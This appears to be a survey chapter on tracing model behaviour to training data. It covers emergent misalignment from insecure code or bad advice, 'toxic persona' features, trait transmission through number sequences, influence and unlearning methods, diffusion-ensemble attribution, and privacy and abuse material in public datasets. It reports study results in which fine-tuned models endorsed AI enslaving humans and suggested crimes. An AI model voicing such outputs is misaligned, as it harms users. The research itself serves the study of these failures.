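In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that had an undisclosed security flaw. The model then gave misaligned answers to a set of selected questions unrelated to code 20% of the time, up from 0% before. Its answers included claims that AI should enslave humans and praise for Nazi ideology.

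Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, nor did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example for teaching. The insecure code alone therefore cannot explain the result, and Betley and colleagues suggest that the assistant's apparent intent also matters.

Fine-tuning on wrong advice can cause misalignment, as fine-tuning on insecure code can. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Searching the car advice for bank robberies would presumably find nothing. When Wang and colleagues mixed correct and wrong answers, misalignment appeared once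 25% of the answers were wrong for health and 75% for code.

*Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026) describes a case in which even reading every training example would not help find the cause. The researchers used the insecure code to make GPT-4.1 misaligned, had it write sequences of numbers, and fine-tuned a second model on them. This could make the second model misaligned too, even after a filter had removed numbers with negative associations, such as 666.

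Gradients can reveal some of these links. *Follow the Gradient* compares the gradients of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure coding examples with those of the harmful answers that a fine-tuned model later gave to questions unrelated to code. In a Mistral model, when one insecure and one secure example were picked at random, the insecure one had the gradient more similar to those of the harmful answers 86.5% of the time. In a Qwen model, the figure was only 60.4%, compared with 50% by chance. These results are evidence of a connection between the code and the answers, but they don't measure how much any example contributed.

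### Hostile characters inside the model

Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to look for the cause inside the model. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers interpret a feature by reading the texts that activate it most. One feature became much more active after fine-tuning on bad advice, and the texts that activated it most were often quotes from morally questionable characters. The researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature.

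They then added this feature to the model's internal activity while it wrote, a technique called steering. Adding the feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their misalignment. Steering shows that the feature affects the output, but it doesn't identify which training texts created the feature. Wang and colleagues propose that the model learned malicious characters in pretraining, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens them because such characters are likely to give bad advice.

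*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) disputes this explanation. Its fine-tuned models gave less malicious answers the further a question's internal representation was from the fine-tuning data (an average rank correlation of −0.73). Models that were only prompted to play an evil character did not show this pattern. Changing the format of the training examples while keeping their content, for instance by turning medical advice into code, cut the misalignment by 52.5% on average.

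Li and colleagues also measured the direction in which fine-tuning had shifted an OLMo model's internal activity. The directions for bad medical and bad financial advice were similar (cosine similarity 0.77), but those for bad medical advice and insecure code were nearly unrelated (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice made it more misaligned. A tracing method that relies on one general direction for "evil" may therefore work for some training data and fail for others.

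### Scoring examples by their effect on a trait

A standard influence function estimates how a training example affects one particular answer, so incidental details of that answer can determine which examples rank highest. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a fine-tuned model whose violent advice about revenge also mentioned identity checks and freedom of speech. Standard influence traced this answer to training examples about legal terms, tax relief and cooking.

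Their method, Concept Influence, measures the effect on a trait instead. It represents the trait as a direction v in the model's internal activity. For "evil", v can be the difference between the activity under instructions to be evil and under instructions to be kind. If a(x, θ) is the activity at one layer when the model processes a text x, the strength of the trait is the dot product v · a(x, θ). With v = (0.6, 0.8) and activity (1, 2), for example, it is 2.2. The score of a training example z is then

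$$I_v(z) = -\,\nabla_\theta\big(v \cdot a(x,\theta)\big)^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z,\theta).$$

The score estimates how much the trait would strengthen if z had more weight in training. The Hessian H and the training gradient are the same as in the standard formula, and only the query gradient changes. The method still needs a text x, and Kowal and colleagues used the fine-tuned model's most evil answers. For the revenge question, Concept Influence pointed to examples about criminality, conspiracy theories and historical oppression.

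To test the scores, the researchers fine-tuned models on four datasets, each with half good and half bad examples. The bad examples were dangerous medical advice, insecure code, extreme opinions or mistakes in school maths, depending on the dataset. The researchers removed the highest-scoring examples, trained again, and had a language model rate the answers from 0 to 100 for how evil they were. In the main tests, with Qwen2.5 7B, removing examples chosen by Concept Influence worked better on all four datasets than removing those chosen by standard influence. Training on the full insecure-code dataset produced an evil score of about 1, and training on only its highest-scoring examples raised that roughly tenfold.

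Concept Influence does not save any computation. Scoring 1,000 examples took 1,170 seconds, compared with 1,161 for standard influence, and neither figure includes the work of approximating the Hessian. At that rate, a million examples would take nearly two weeks on the same hardware. Kowal and colleagues also derived two shortcuts that need no gradients:

- Projection difference subtracts the trait's strength in the model's own answer from its strength in the training answer, and took 142 seconds.
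- The vector filter uses only the trait's strength in the training answer, and took 57 seconds.

Both did well when the training examples resembled the test questions, as with medical advice. The vector filter sometimes failed completely on the maths mistakes.

The researchers also tried the methods on OpenAssistant, a dataset of conversations written by people. Training a Qwen model on all the English conversations raised its score for following instructions from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training it on only the 5% of examples that the vector filter rated safest also raised the instruction score to 67, but the evil score rose only to 0.8. The simplest method did best on this dataset, although there was little evil to remove.

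These retraining results are causal evidence about the groups of examples the methods select. They do not show how much a single example contributed, or whether a classifier that uses only the text could have found the same groups.

### Some bad advice matters more

Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, included such a classifier in their tests. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice, after which about 45% of its answers to 44 test questions were misaligned. They then removed a fifth of the advice in different ways and trained 12 new models for each way.

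| The 20% of examples removed | Misaligned answers (approximate) |
|---|---|
| Random examples | 45% |
| Highest influence | 40% |
| Lowest influence | 55% |
| Most harmful according to WildGuard | 45% |
| Least harmful according to WildGuard | 47% |

Although all the examples were bad advice, removing the fifth with the lowest influence made the model considerably worse. In another test, the researchers sorted the advice by influence and trained separate models on each tenth. The top tenth produced about 20 percentage points more misalignment than a random tenth, and the bottom tenth about 20 points less. The tenths in between mostly followed the same order, so the scores help predict the effect of ordinary examples as well as extreme ones.

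WildGuard, the safety classifier that did well at finding unsafe conversations in *DATE-LM*, was less useful for ranking examples that were all harmful. When Paulo and colleagues mixed good and bad advice equally, WildGuard separated the two almost perfectly, and much better than EK-FAC. But removing the examples WildGuard selected changed the misalignment rate no more than removing those EK-FAC selected. LESS showed a similar pattern in *DATE-LM*.

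The influence scores used the misaligned model's own answers as queries, the kind of query that failed badly there. One possible reason for the better result is that Paulo and colleagues compared ten answers to each question, giving one sign to answers more aligned than average and the opposite sign to those less aligned. This removes much of what the answers have in common, as does contrasting correct and incorrect sentences.

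The effects of single examples do not add up. Training on a random 5% of the advice produced slightly more misalignment than training on all of it. Models trained only on low-influence advice still became misaligned. Such advice also taught the narrow task less well, which explains part of the difference in misalignment. Models trained on the fifth of the advice with the lowest influence gave bad career advice just under 80% of the time, compared with about 95% for models trained on the full dataset.

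The rankings apply mainly to the model that produced them. Influence scores from repeated training runs of one model had a rank correlation of 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, the correlation was mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for car advice and sometimes negative for career and educational advice. Filtering OLMo's training data with another model's scores generally worked less well than filtering it with OLMo's own.

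The scores also don't explain why some advice has more effect. Examples with high influence tended to be more overconfident and more clearly wrong, but the relationship was only moderate. Choosing examples by qualities like these changed the misalignment rate less than choosing them by influence.

### Searching web text for the personas

If fine-tuning strengthens characters already present in a model, their source should be in the pretraining corpus. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for this source using four open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They fine-tuned each on good and bad advice and identified features that were more active after the bad advice. They then steered the models with these features to find which could cause misalignment. Steering with the strongest feature, found in Gemma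 3 27B, produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning.

The developers of these models have not published their pretraining corpora, so the researchers used one million web documents from OLMo 3's corpus as a stand-in. They ranked the documents by how strongly each activated a feature on average. Many of the top-ranked documents were about villains in fiction and role-play, or about domination and coercive control. Others shared little except sarcasm or mockery. Blogs, political opinion pieces and fan pages about fictional characters were common sources.

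This correlation doesn't show that such documents created the features. A feature for villains would respond to villain stories whether or not it came from them, and the stories in the sample may never have been in the models' training data. The researchers therefore tested whether training on the documents could produce misalignment. For each of three features, they selected 1,000 suitable documents, had a model write a matching question for each, and cleaned up the text without changing its content or tone. For comparison, they had GPT-4o-mini write new questions and answers based on the same documents. The table shows the results of fine-tuning Gemma 3 27B on each version, with smaller and larger training steps.

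| Training data | Step size | Misaligned answers | Incoherent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written documents | Smaller | 2.5% | 20.0% |
| Human-written documents | Larger | 4.6% | 32.1% |
| Model-written pairs | Smaller | 2.1% | 4.6% |
| Model-written pairs | Larger | 10.4% | 9.6% |

The human-written documents did not reproduce the behaviour. With larger steps, they mostly made the model incoherent, and the results for Gemma 2 and Llama were similar. Training on the model-written pairs did cause misalignment, even when the pairs used for one Gemma model were based on documents found with the other.

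Incoherent answers make the comparison a little less clear because they cannot count as misaligned. Among coherent answers, the misalignment rates with larger steps were about 7% for the human-written documents and 12% for the model-written pairs. These figures come from 240 answers to eight questions, so the exact gap is uncertain.

The subject matter still had some effect. Model-written pairs based on random documents produced 4.0% misalignment in Gemma 3 and 3.8% in Gemma 2, compared with 10.4% and 6.3% for pairs based on the selected documents. Vetter and colleagues conclude that the content accounts for most of the effect. That fits Gemma 3, but in Gemma 2 the random documents produced more than half as much misalignment as the selected ones.

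It is unclear what the human-written documents lacked. They were also paired with matching questions, so the question-and-answer layout alone is not enough, but a blog post still reads differently from an assistant's reply. Wang and colleagues found a similar result with human-written mistakes, such as wrong maths solutions and insecure code from real software. Misalignment was below 1% once they excluded models with too many incoherent answers. But those mistakes were less malicious than the invented advice, so the test does not rule out an effect from more malicious human writing.

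Fine-tuning a model on a document after pretraining also differs from leaving the document out of pretraining. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing the effect of leaving documents out by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. One model's training corpus excluded most discussion of AI, including stories about hostile machines such as HAL 9000. That model chose the harmful option 31% of the time in multiple-choice scenarios about an AI assistant, compared with 45% for a model trained on the unfiltered corpus.

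Adding invented documents about misbehaving AI, which made up about 1% of the corpus, raised the rate from 45% to 51%, while adding documents about well-behaved AI lowered it to 9%. On questions for which the researchers had written no matching documents, the documents about misbehaving AI made no difference, but those about well-behaved AI lowered the rate from 40% to 6%. Descriptions of AI in a corpus can therefore affect how a model behaves when it acts as an AI. But the filter removed harmless discussion of AI along with the stories, so the experiment does not show that the stories about AI villains caused the behavior.

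### Suppressing toxic language during training

*IF-GUIDE* (Coalson, Bae and colleagues, 2025) used influence scores to change the training itself to reduce toxic language. In this study, which Matlin and colleagues cite, deleting the most influential documents hardly helped. Even removing half of the corpus this way reduced toxicity by only a third, and it made the model worse at predicting ordinary text.

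Their method, IF-Guide, therefore scores single tokens by the difference between their influence on toxic and on harmless text. This is possible because the loss on a document is a sum over its tokens, so its gradient splits in the same way. The software gives priority to documents with many high-scoring tokens, selects those tokens and their immediate neighbours, and stops at about 2% of the corpus. If T is the set of selected tokens in a document, the new training loss is

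$$-\sum_{t \notin T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}) + \sum_{t \in T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}).$$

The first sum is the usual training penalty. The second has the opposite sign, so training makes the selected tokens less likely.

The researchers tested this on models with up to about 1 billion parameters, trained on 1 billion tokens of web text. They generated 25 continuations of each prompt and counted the prompts with at least one toxic continuation. The table shows the results for Pythia 1B. The last column gives results from a classifier for implicit toxicity, such as stereotypes and veiled insults.

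| Method | Toxic | Implicitly toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 59.1% | 56.3% |
| Removing documents with banned words | 44.8% | 45.5% |
| Removing documents a classifier rates as toxic | 35.7% | 41.0% |
| Further training on human preferences | 43.3% | 40.6% |
| Steering word choice with a second model | 13.8% | 27.8% |
| IF-Guide | 6.5% | 23.0% |

Across four models, IF-Guide cut the share of prompts with a toxic continuation by a factor of 6.8 to 10.4. Implicit toxicity, which is closer to the biased output discussed in earlier sections, fell much less. General ability also declined, with Pythia 1B correctly predicting the last word of a passage 46.4% of the time, down from 50.9%.

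Scores from a model with 160 million parameters worked about as well for larger models as their own scores did. Scoring the corpus on one GPU took 7.5 hours with the small model and 145 hours with a model of about 1 billion parameters. Processing gradients in batches and at lower numerical precision accounted for a factor of about 2.5 in that speedup. Influence on misalignment transferred less well between models in the bad-advice study, perhaps because toxic wording depends less than misalignment does on what a particular model has already learned.

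The large reduction does not show that the selected tokens had caused most of the toxicity, because penalising a slur teaches a model to avoid it, whatever the model would otherwise have learned from it. In a further test, Coalson and colleagues found the direction in the IF-Guide model's activity that separates toxic from harmless prompts. Subtracting enough of it made the model produce toxic text for every prompt, so the model had probably learned to suppress such text but could still produce it. The row for documents that a classifier rates as toxic is better evidence of cause, because the researchers replaced those documents with clean text and trained a new model. The share of prompts with a toxic continuation fell from 59.1% to 35.7%, which suggests that the removed documents accounted for a substantial part of the toxicity.

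## Removing data to see whether the output changes

A counterfactual test compares a model's output with that of a model trained without certain data. Researchers have done this by training models on Dolma with and without Reddit, and by deleting newspaper articles to check the influence scores for word embeddings. The method doesn't require gradients or matching words, but each new question requires at least one new training run.

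### What retraining costs

A researcher would have to train a million and one models to test every example in a set of a million. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2024) note in *An Efficient Framework for Crediting Data Contributors of Diffusion Models* that training a single diffusion model can take hundreds of GPU days. At 100 GPU days per run, a million runs would take about 270 years on a thousand GPUs.

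One extra run per example may not be enough either, because changing the random seed can alter a model more than removing one example does. In their work on LoRIF, Li and colleagues measured the effect of removing each of 50 training examples from the data for a small version of GPT-2. For each of 50 seeds, they trained one model on all the data and 50 models that each lacked one example, or 2,550 models in total. Averaged over the seeds, the measured effects had a correlation of 0.36 with the estimates of an existing gradient method. Single examples therefore had some predictable effect in this small model, but measuring it took thousands of runs.

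Researchers also have to decide what to keep the same when they train the second model. *Position* (2026), an argument for studying how models change during training, points out that data seen late in training has more influence. Measuring an example's effect on one particular model is therefore different from measuring its effect on a typical model trained on the same data in another order. Removing a large dataset also leaves the second model with less to learn from, and it may do worse for that reason alone.

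### Unlearning a dataset

Isonuma and Titov (2024), in *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models*, avoid retraining by making a finished model forget a dataset. Their method, UnTrac, adjusts the parameters to raise the loss on the chosen dataset instead of lowering it. It then measures how the loss changes on a set of test sentences, such as toxic ones:

$$I = L(\text{test}, \theta_{\text{after}}) - L(\text{test}, \theta_{\text{before}}).$$

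If forgetting a dataset makes the toxic sentences much less likely, the dataset gets a high score. A faster version, somewhat like DABGO, instead makes the model forget the test sentences and measures how much the loss rises on each training dataset, so one round of unlearning covers all the datasets.

Isonuma and Titov tested both versions on a language model with 125 million parameters, which they trained on eight datasets, including Wikipedia, news, books and web pages. To find the true effects, they trained models that each left out one dataset, for the same number of steps. The table shows the correlation between estimated and true effects. The last column gives the best of five gradient methods, chosen separately for each row.

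| Test sentences | Dataset sizes | Unlearn each dataset | Unlearn the test sentences | Best gradient method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | Equal | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Toxic | Unequal | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.07 |
| Gender-biased | Equal | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| Gender-biased | Unequal | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.58 |
| False | Equal | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| False | Unequal | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.08 |

Unlearning did clearly better on toxic text, where the datasets differed most in their true effects. For biased text, the advantage disappeared when the datasets had unequal sizes. The correlations are also very uncertain because there were only eight datasets. Isonuma and Titov averaged them over several subsets of the test sentences to make them more reliable, but the number of datasets stayed the same.

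The scores are also imperfect evidence about bias, because a dataset can make biased sentences more likely just by teaching the model English. The web pages and the books had the largest true effects on toxic text, but the books may have contributed mainly fluent prose. Subtracting the effect on matching harmless sentences, as Sindlinger and colleagues did with correct and incorrect grammar, would help separate a dataset's effect on bias from its effect on fluency.

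Like IF-Guide's penalties, unlearning can suppress things the model would have learned from other data. Isonuma and Titov think the method needs more comparisons with real removals before it is ready for practical use.

### Switching off the parts that saw an image

Zheng Dai and David Gifford, then both at MIT, designed an image generator that let them remove any training image after training. *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (Dai and Gifford, 2024) describes the design, and a larger study followed in *Nature Communications* in August 2026.

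Their generator is a diffusion ensemble, a group of diffusion models each trained on a different part of the data. At every step of noise removal, each model predicts the noise in the picture, and the software averages the predictions. To remove a training image, the researchers switch off every model trained on it, then generate the picture again from the same starting noise.

This works only if every other training image was used to train at least one component that stays on when those components are switched off. Suppose there are four components, A to D, and each image is assigned to a different pair. There are six pairs, so the ensemble can handle six images. Switching off A and B removes only the image assigned to that pair, because each of the other five was assigned to C, D or both. The number of possible combinations grows quickly as components are added. With 22 components and 11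 for each image, there are 705,432 combinations, so 22 training runs can replace hundreds of thousands.

The remaining components were not trained on the removed image, so it no longer influences the output. The other training images also lose influence, because on average half of the components trained on them are now off. This probably makes most changes larger than the missing image alone would make them. An output that hardly changes is therefore strong evidence that the image was unnecessary, while a large change is weaker evidence that the image mattered.

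Dai and Gifford repeat the removal for every source in the training data, where a source can be one image, one artist or one person. They call the largest resulting change the counterfactual radius:

$$R(y) = \max_{s}\; d(y, y_{-s}),$$

where y is the generated picture, y₋ₛ is the version without source s, and d is a measure of how different two pictures are. A radius of zero means that the picture would have been the same whichever source was missing.

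### Attribution decay

For their 2026 study, Dai and Gifford trained 24 ensembles on between 256 and 162,770 images from seven public collections, including faces, paintings and tiny photos of objects. MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026) reports that the ensembles' pictures were about as good as those from 24 ordinary diffusion models trained on the same data.

The radius shrank as the training set grew, following a power law:

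$$R \approx C\,n^{-b},$$

where n is the number of training images and C and b are positive constants. If b were 0.25, for example, a training set 16 times as large would halve the radius. Dai and Gifford call this attribution decay.

The decay also appeared when the researchers removed whole groups of related images. According to Kaptur's *Can AI images be traced back to their sources*, an analysis from the photo-licensing industry, they removed every image of one person at a time in six ensembles and every image by one artist in two. Removing all works by Robert Campin substantially changed a picture from a model trained on 1,336 artworks. Removing all works by Thomas Jones left a picture from a model trained on 50,000 artworks essentially unchanged, even though the picture's closest match was one of his paintings.

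Even in a small model, not every picture depends on a single artist. Yavuz (2026), in *‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find*, reproduces a portrait that looks nearly the same whichever artist is left out of the training data. The model was trained on the work of 744 artists. The 1,336 artworks in the 2024 preprint are also by 744 artists, so the training data is probably the same as in the Campin example.

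Several checks make it unlikely that the design of the ensemble caused the decay:

- Dai and Gifford trained 1,282 separate models on small sets of handwritten digits, leaving data out in the ordinary way, and the decay appeared there too.
- It persisted when they removed the same fraction of the data from large and small training sets.
- It also appeared in models that take text prompts.

The evidence for the decline is strongest when similarity is measured by differences between pixels. In the preprint, the decline was not statistically significant for two of the four other measures. MIT reports that the decline was significant in the 2026 study for differences in both pixels and meaning.

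"Unattributable" usually means that the output changes too little to notice. A radius of exactly zero, where nothing changes at all, is rare. The preprint describes a model that drew digits using only black and white pixels, with its training images sorted into 190 groups. Of 3,731 generated digits, 14 stayed identical whichever group was removed.

The study also casts doubt on tracing by resemblance. Kaptur reports that in models trained on tens of thousands of images, the training image most similar to a picture was almost never the one whose removal changed it most. The two images can differ because a model can learn what a face looks like from thousands of portraits and still produce a face that happens to resemble one of them.

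Dai and Gifford suspect that redundancy explains the decay. If the model can learn the same thing from many images, removing one makes little difference. This would fit the finding in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* that redundant documents make attribution less accurate. Developers often delete duplicates so that a model is less likely to memorise them. If Dai and Gifford are right, this might also make the remaining images easier to identify as causes.

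### No single example, but the whole dataset

Dai argues that it makes little sense to attribute an output to an image if removing that image doesn't change the output. But when the output is biased, finding no change after removing one image doesn't show that the training data as a whole had no effect.

Suppose 100,000 of a million training pictures of engineers show women, and the rest show men. Removing one picture of a woman lowers women's share by about 0.00009 percentage points, and removing one of a man raises it by about 0.00001. Nobody could detect either change in a model's output, so no single picture is responsible for the imbalance. But a model that reproduces women's 10% share of the pictures will still draw nine men for every woman.

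The effect of removing a group of examples also differs from the sum of the effects of removing each one alone. Reaching an even split by deletion alone would require removing 800,000 pictures of men. Their separate effects add up to about 8 percentage points, but removing them together raises women's share by 40 points, from 10% to 50%, because each deletion shrinks the collection and so later deletions raise the share by more. *SurrogateSHAP* (Lu, Gadgil and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work showing that sums of individual influence estimates often understate a group's effect in real models as well.

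The choice of which pictures to remove also matters. Removing 400,000 of the million at random would leave women's share at about 10%. If 400,000 came from one website where only 1% of the engineers are women, removing that website's pictures would raise the share to 16%.

Serrà, Goswami and colleagues (2026), in *Training Data Attribution in Diffusion Models via Mirrored Unlearning and Noise-Consistent Skew*, found a comparable contrast in small image generators. After they removed a random 40% of the training images and retrained from scratch, the same starting noise still produced very similar pictures. They then used an unlearning method to choose the most influential 2% of training images for each of 20 pictures, removed all 20 sets together and retrained. On a scale where 0.5 means the pictures changed no more than after random removal and 1 means they always changed more, the results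 for three datasets were 0.90, 0.84 and 0.76. Because the combined sets made up as much as 40% of the data, the test does not show that removing only the 2% chosen for a picture would have changed it.

A single picture is a poor test of bias, as the website example also shows. If removing the website raises the share of women from 10% to 16%, as few as 6 of every 100 pictures may change from a man to a woman. Someone who regenerated one picture of a man would usually get a man again and could conclude that the website had no effect. Dai and Gifford measured changes in individual pictures, but testing for bias requires generating many pictures with each model and comparing the shares of women.

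### Dividing responsibility between sources

Redundancy can hide the effect of large groups too. Suppose that two websites each have enough pictures of male engineers to give a model the same strong preference for men, 40 percentage points above an even split. Removing either website alone changes nothing because the other is still there, so a test that removes one source at a time would miss the influence of both. Dai and Gifford acknowledge in the preprint that they did not test removing several sources together.

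The Shapley value, a formula from game theory, handles such cases by averaging over every possible combination of sources. For source i out of n, it is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{S \not\ni i} \binom{n-1}{|S|}^{-1}\big[F(S \cup \{i\}) - F(S)\big],$$

where F(S) is the bias of a model trained only on the sources in S. The first website adds 40 points to a model that has neither and nothing to a model that already has the second. The average is 20 points, and the same is true of the second website, so the two values add up to the whole preference.

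The exact calculation requires training a separate model on every combination of sources, which means over a million models for 20 sources. Lin and colleagues instead shrink a trained model and briefly fine-tune a copy on each combination in a sample. They report that this method identified important contributors better than earlier attribution methods did, in tests that included the demographic diversity of generated celebrity faces. Because the original model was trained on all the data, the copies may retain some influence from a source left out of the fine-tuning.

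Lu and colleagues do not train any models. They assume that removing a source changes which prompts a model can handle, but not the images it generates for the remaining prompts. They report finding the sources of misleading correlations in medical images this way. But as long as any remaining source has pictures labelled "engineer", the method predicts that the prompt will produce the same share of women as before, so it cannot show that the removed source affected that share.

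### How far the results reach

The largest training set in the 2026 study had 162,770 images, while Kaptur puts those of commercial generators at around a billion. If the power law holds at that scale, single images should matter even less. But commercial generators also produce near-copies of training images, in roughly one of every million pictures, and the source of a near-copy is usually obvious.

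Nobody can apply the ablation method to an existing commercial model, because it works only if the developer has trained the model in separate parts from the start. It is also unclear whether language models show the same decay. Grosse and colleagues found that influence on an answer was spread over many passages, which suggests that they may, but the study estimated influence from gradients and did not remove any data.

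Dai and Gifford see consequences for copyright. Proving infringement usually involves showing that the copier had access to the work, and if a model would have produced the same picture without a work, access to that work was apparently unnecessary. Gifford argues that companies should adopt the method to show that their pictures do not derive from individual works. Dai finds the result ironic and told Yavuz that "the more infringement you do, the less infringing the output is". However, deleting the file of a famous painting does not remove the painting from the training data if copies, parodies and photographs of it remain, which weakens this defence.

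James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told MIT that if attribution worked, it would show whether a similarity came from copying or coincidence. He thinks the study gives reason to expect that attribution will fail for the models people care about, so courts will need other ways to assess copying.

Suppose an engineer complains that an image generator draws only men in her profession, and asks why. Quite possibly no single training image is responsible, but the developer can still investigate the pattern. It can count the women in the training pictures of engineers. It can also retrain the model without a particular website, or with a more balanced set of pictures, and check whether the share of women in the output changes. Using smaller models would make such tests affordable, though the results might not hold for the full-sized one.

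When a model falsely accuses a named person, removing the pages that mention the person could well change the answer if there are only a few of them, because there may be little redundancy. Searching the training data for the name is a sensible first step, and a removal test can then check whether the pages found made a difference.

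## What publishing training data exposes, and ways to restrict access

Publishing training data lets outsiders use every tracing method, but it also exposes private documents, illegal images, copyrighted books and business secrets. For example, someone whom a model falsely accuses can search a public corpus for the pages behind the accusation, but anyone else can search it for that person's home address.

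### Personal documents in CommonPool

DataComp CommonPool is a public collection of 12.8 billion captioned web images, released in 2023 as a successor to LAION-5B. Its makers warned that it very likely contained sensitive material. Their download software blurs faces by default, and the site hosting the dataset has a tool for people who want their information removed.

*A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson et al., 2025) examined a random 0.1% of the collection, or 12.8 million entries. To find résumés, the researchers used software to extract text from the images, searched it for words such as "resume", and inspected the results by eye. Of 3,634 images, 805 showed legible résumés that were not obviously fake. For 168 of these, the researchers found a public profile or news page that matched at least three details, such as job title and city.

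Multiplying by 1,000 gives 168,000 such images in the whole collection, with a confidence interval of 136,000 to 200,000. The true number is probably higher, because the search missed some résumés and some real people have no public profile. The résumés included home addresses, disabilities, religion, criminal records and the birth dates of the writers' children. The sample also contained passports, credit cards with their security codes, and a picture of an unconscious child in a hospital bed, captioned with the child's full name and condition.

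The protections worked only partly. Hong and colleagues estimate that the face detector missed faces in at least 100 million images. For the faces it did find, the dataset lists their positions so that software can blur them, but anyone can use the same positions to cut the faces out. The removal tool helps only people who know they are in the dataset. In one case, an account with the owner's name had posted a document showing a social security number, but CommonPool linked to a copy on another site, so deleting the original post would not have removed that copy.

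### Child abuse images in LAION-5B

In December 2023, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) reported hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B. The search relied mainly on hashes, which are short codes calculated from files. Child-protection organisations keep lists of the hashes of known abuse images, so software can recognise these images without anyone looking at them. Classifiers and searches for similar images identified further candidates.

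According to Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, the researchers did not view any abuse images and reported the images' addresses to child-protection organisations in the United States and Canada. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed* reports 3,226 suspected instances, of which outside organisations confirmed 1,008. The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023) reports that the researchers had examined about 32 million entries and considered their count a significant underestimate.

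LAION immediately withdrew LAION-5B and LAION-400M and urged users to delete their copies or remove the suspected links, but it had no way to enforce this. In August 2024 it released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, with 5.5 billion pairs, to people who state their affiliation and agree to use it for research. To find the links to remove, LAION took the hashes it had calculated for every image in early 2023 to guard against tampering and compared them with more than 16 million hashes from child-protection organisations (LAION, 2024). It found 2,236 matches and deleted the links without opening them.

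LAION also removed tens of millions of other pairs that a classifier and a word filter had marked as suspicious. As a result, someone who compares the old and new versions will find millions of missing links but cannot tell which ones led to abuse images.

LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound because many of the links were probably dead, but the bound applies only to images on the lists. The hashes LAION used match only exact copies, so they would have missed resized copies of known images and any images nobody had reported.

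LAION's own filters had missed these images, and outsiders found them because the dataset was public. Outsiders can't run the same check on a company's closed dataset. But publication also spread the material. Thiel told 404 Media that anyone who had downloaded the full dataset had illegal images, unless they had taken extraordinary measures to avoid it.

The cleaning makes some tracing harder. A stricter version of Re-LAION-5B leaves out about 176 million pairs, or 3% of the original, to remove most sexual content. A researcher who used it to trace sexualised pictures of women generated by early versions of Stable Diffusion would lack some of the most relevant examples.

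### Copyrighted books and business secrets

A public corpus lets authors check whether it contains their books, and what they find can become evidence in court. How a developer obtained the copies can matter as much as how it used them. In 2025 an American judge ruled largely in favour of Anthropic on fair use of books for training, but Willison wrote that the company was "still in trouble for stealing books". A published list of files could therefore expose a developer to claims even if a court accepts the training itself.

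When the training corpus is secret, authors have to rely on the model's output as evidence. Advanced Television's *OpenAI has to open training data* (2024) describes a suit in which novelists pointed to ChatGPT's detailed summaries of their books. They claimed that OpenAI had downloaded hundreds of thousands of books from pirate libraries. In 2023, the company had stopped disclosing its training materials to keep an advantage over competitors.

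That advantage lies partly in how a developer chooses, filters and mixes its data. For example, Willison, citing 404 Media, describes internal messages leaked from the chip maker Nvidia in 2024 about collecting millions of videos, mostly from YouTube, for a model called Cosmos. Software downloaded the videos through a rotating set of internet addresses. Competitors could learn from this how to build a similar dataset, and people who post videos could learn that Nvidia may have used their work. It would be hard to inform those people without also informing competitors.

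### Audits that create sensitive data

A bias audit can itself produce sensitive data. Girrbach and colleagues' audit of LAION-400M created labels for the apparent race and gender of 200 million people in web pictures. Someone could use these labels to find pictures of one ethnic group or to train surveillance software, so the researchers restrict access to them. Anyone who requests the labels, or the classifiers that produced them, must accept terms of use. The researchers also rule out predictive policing, biometric identification and commercial profiling.

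They released the positions of the people, the written descriptions and the generated pictures without this restriction. The descriptions weaken the restriction because many contain information similar to what it covers. One example in the paper calls the person "a woman", and another mentions traditional Middle Eastern clothing. Someone with enough computing power could also build new classifiers by following the published method, so the restriction mainly makes misuse take more work.

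Creating labels like these can also be illegal in the European Union. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data even when they are already public. It prohibits processing "special categories" of personal data unless an exception applies. These categories include racial or ethnic origin, health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation, but not gender.

The EU's AI Act contained an exception for detecting bias, but only for providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) replaced it with a broader one, Article 4a. According to Fazlioglu, in *Rewriting the rules of AI*, the change took effect on 27 July 2026. Companies that provide or use other AI systems and models may now also process special categories of data to detect and correct bias. All of them must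 meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
- The company limits re-use of the data and protects them with up-to-date security, including replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people with a duty of confidentiality have access, and the company documents that access.
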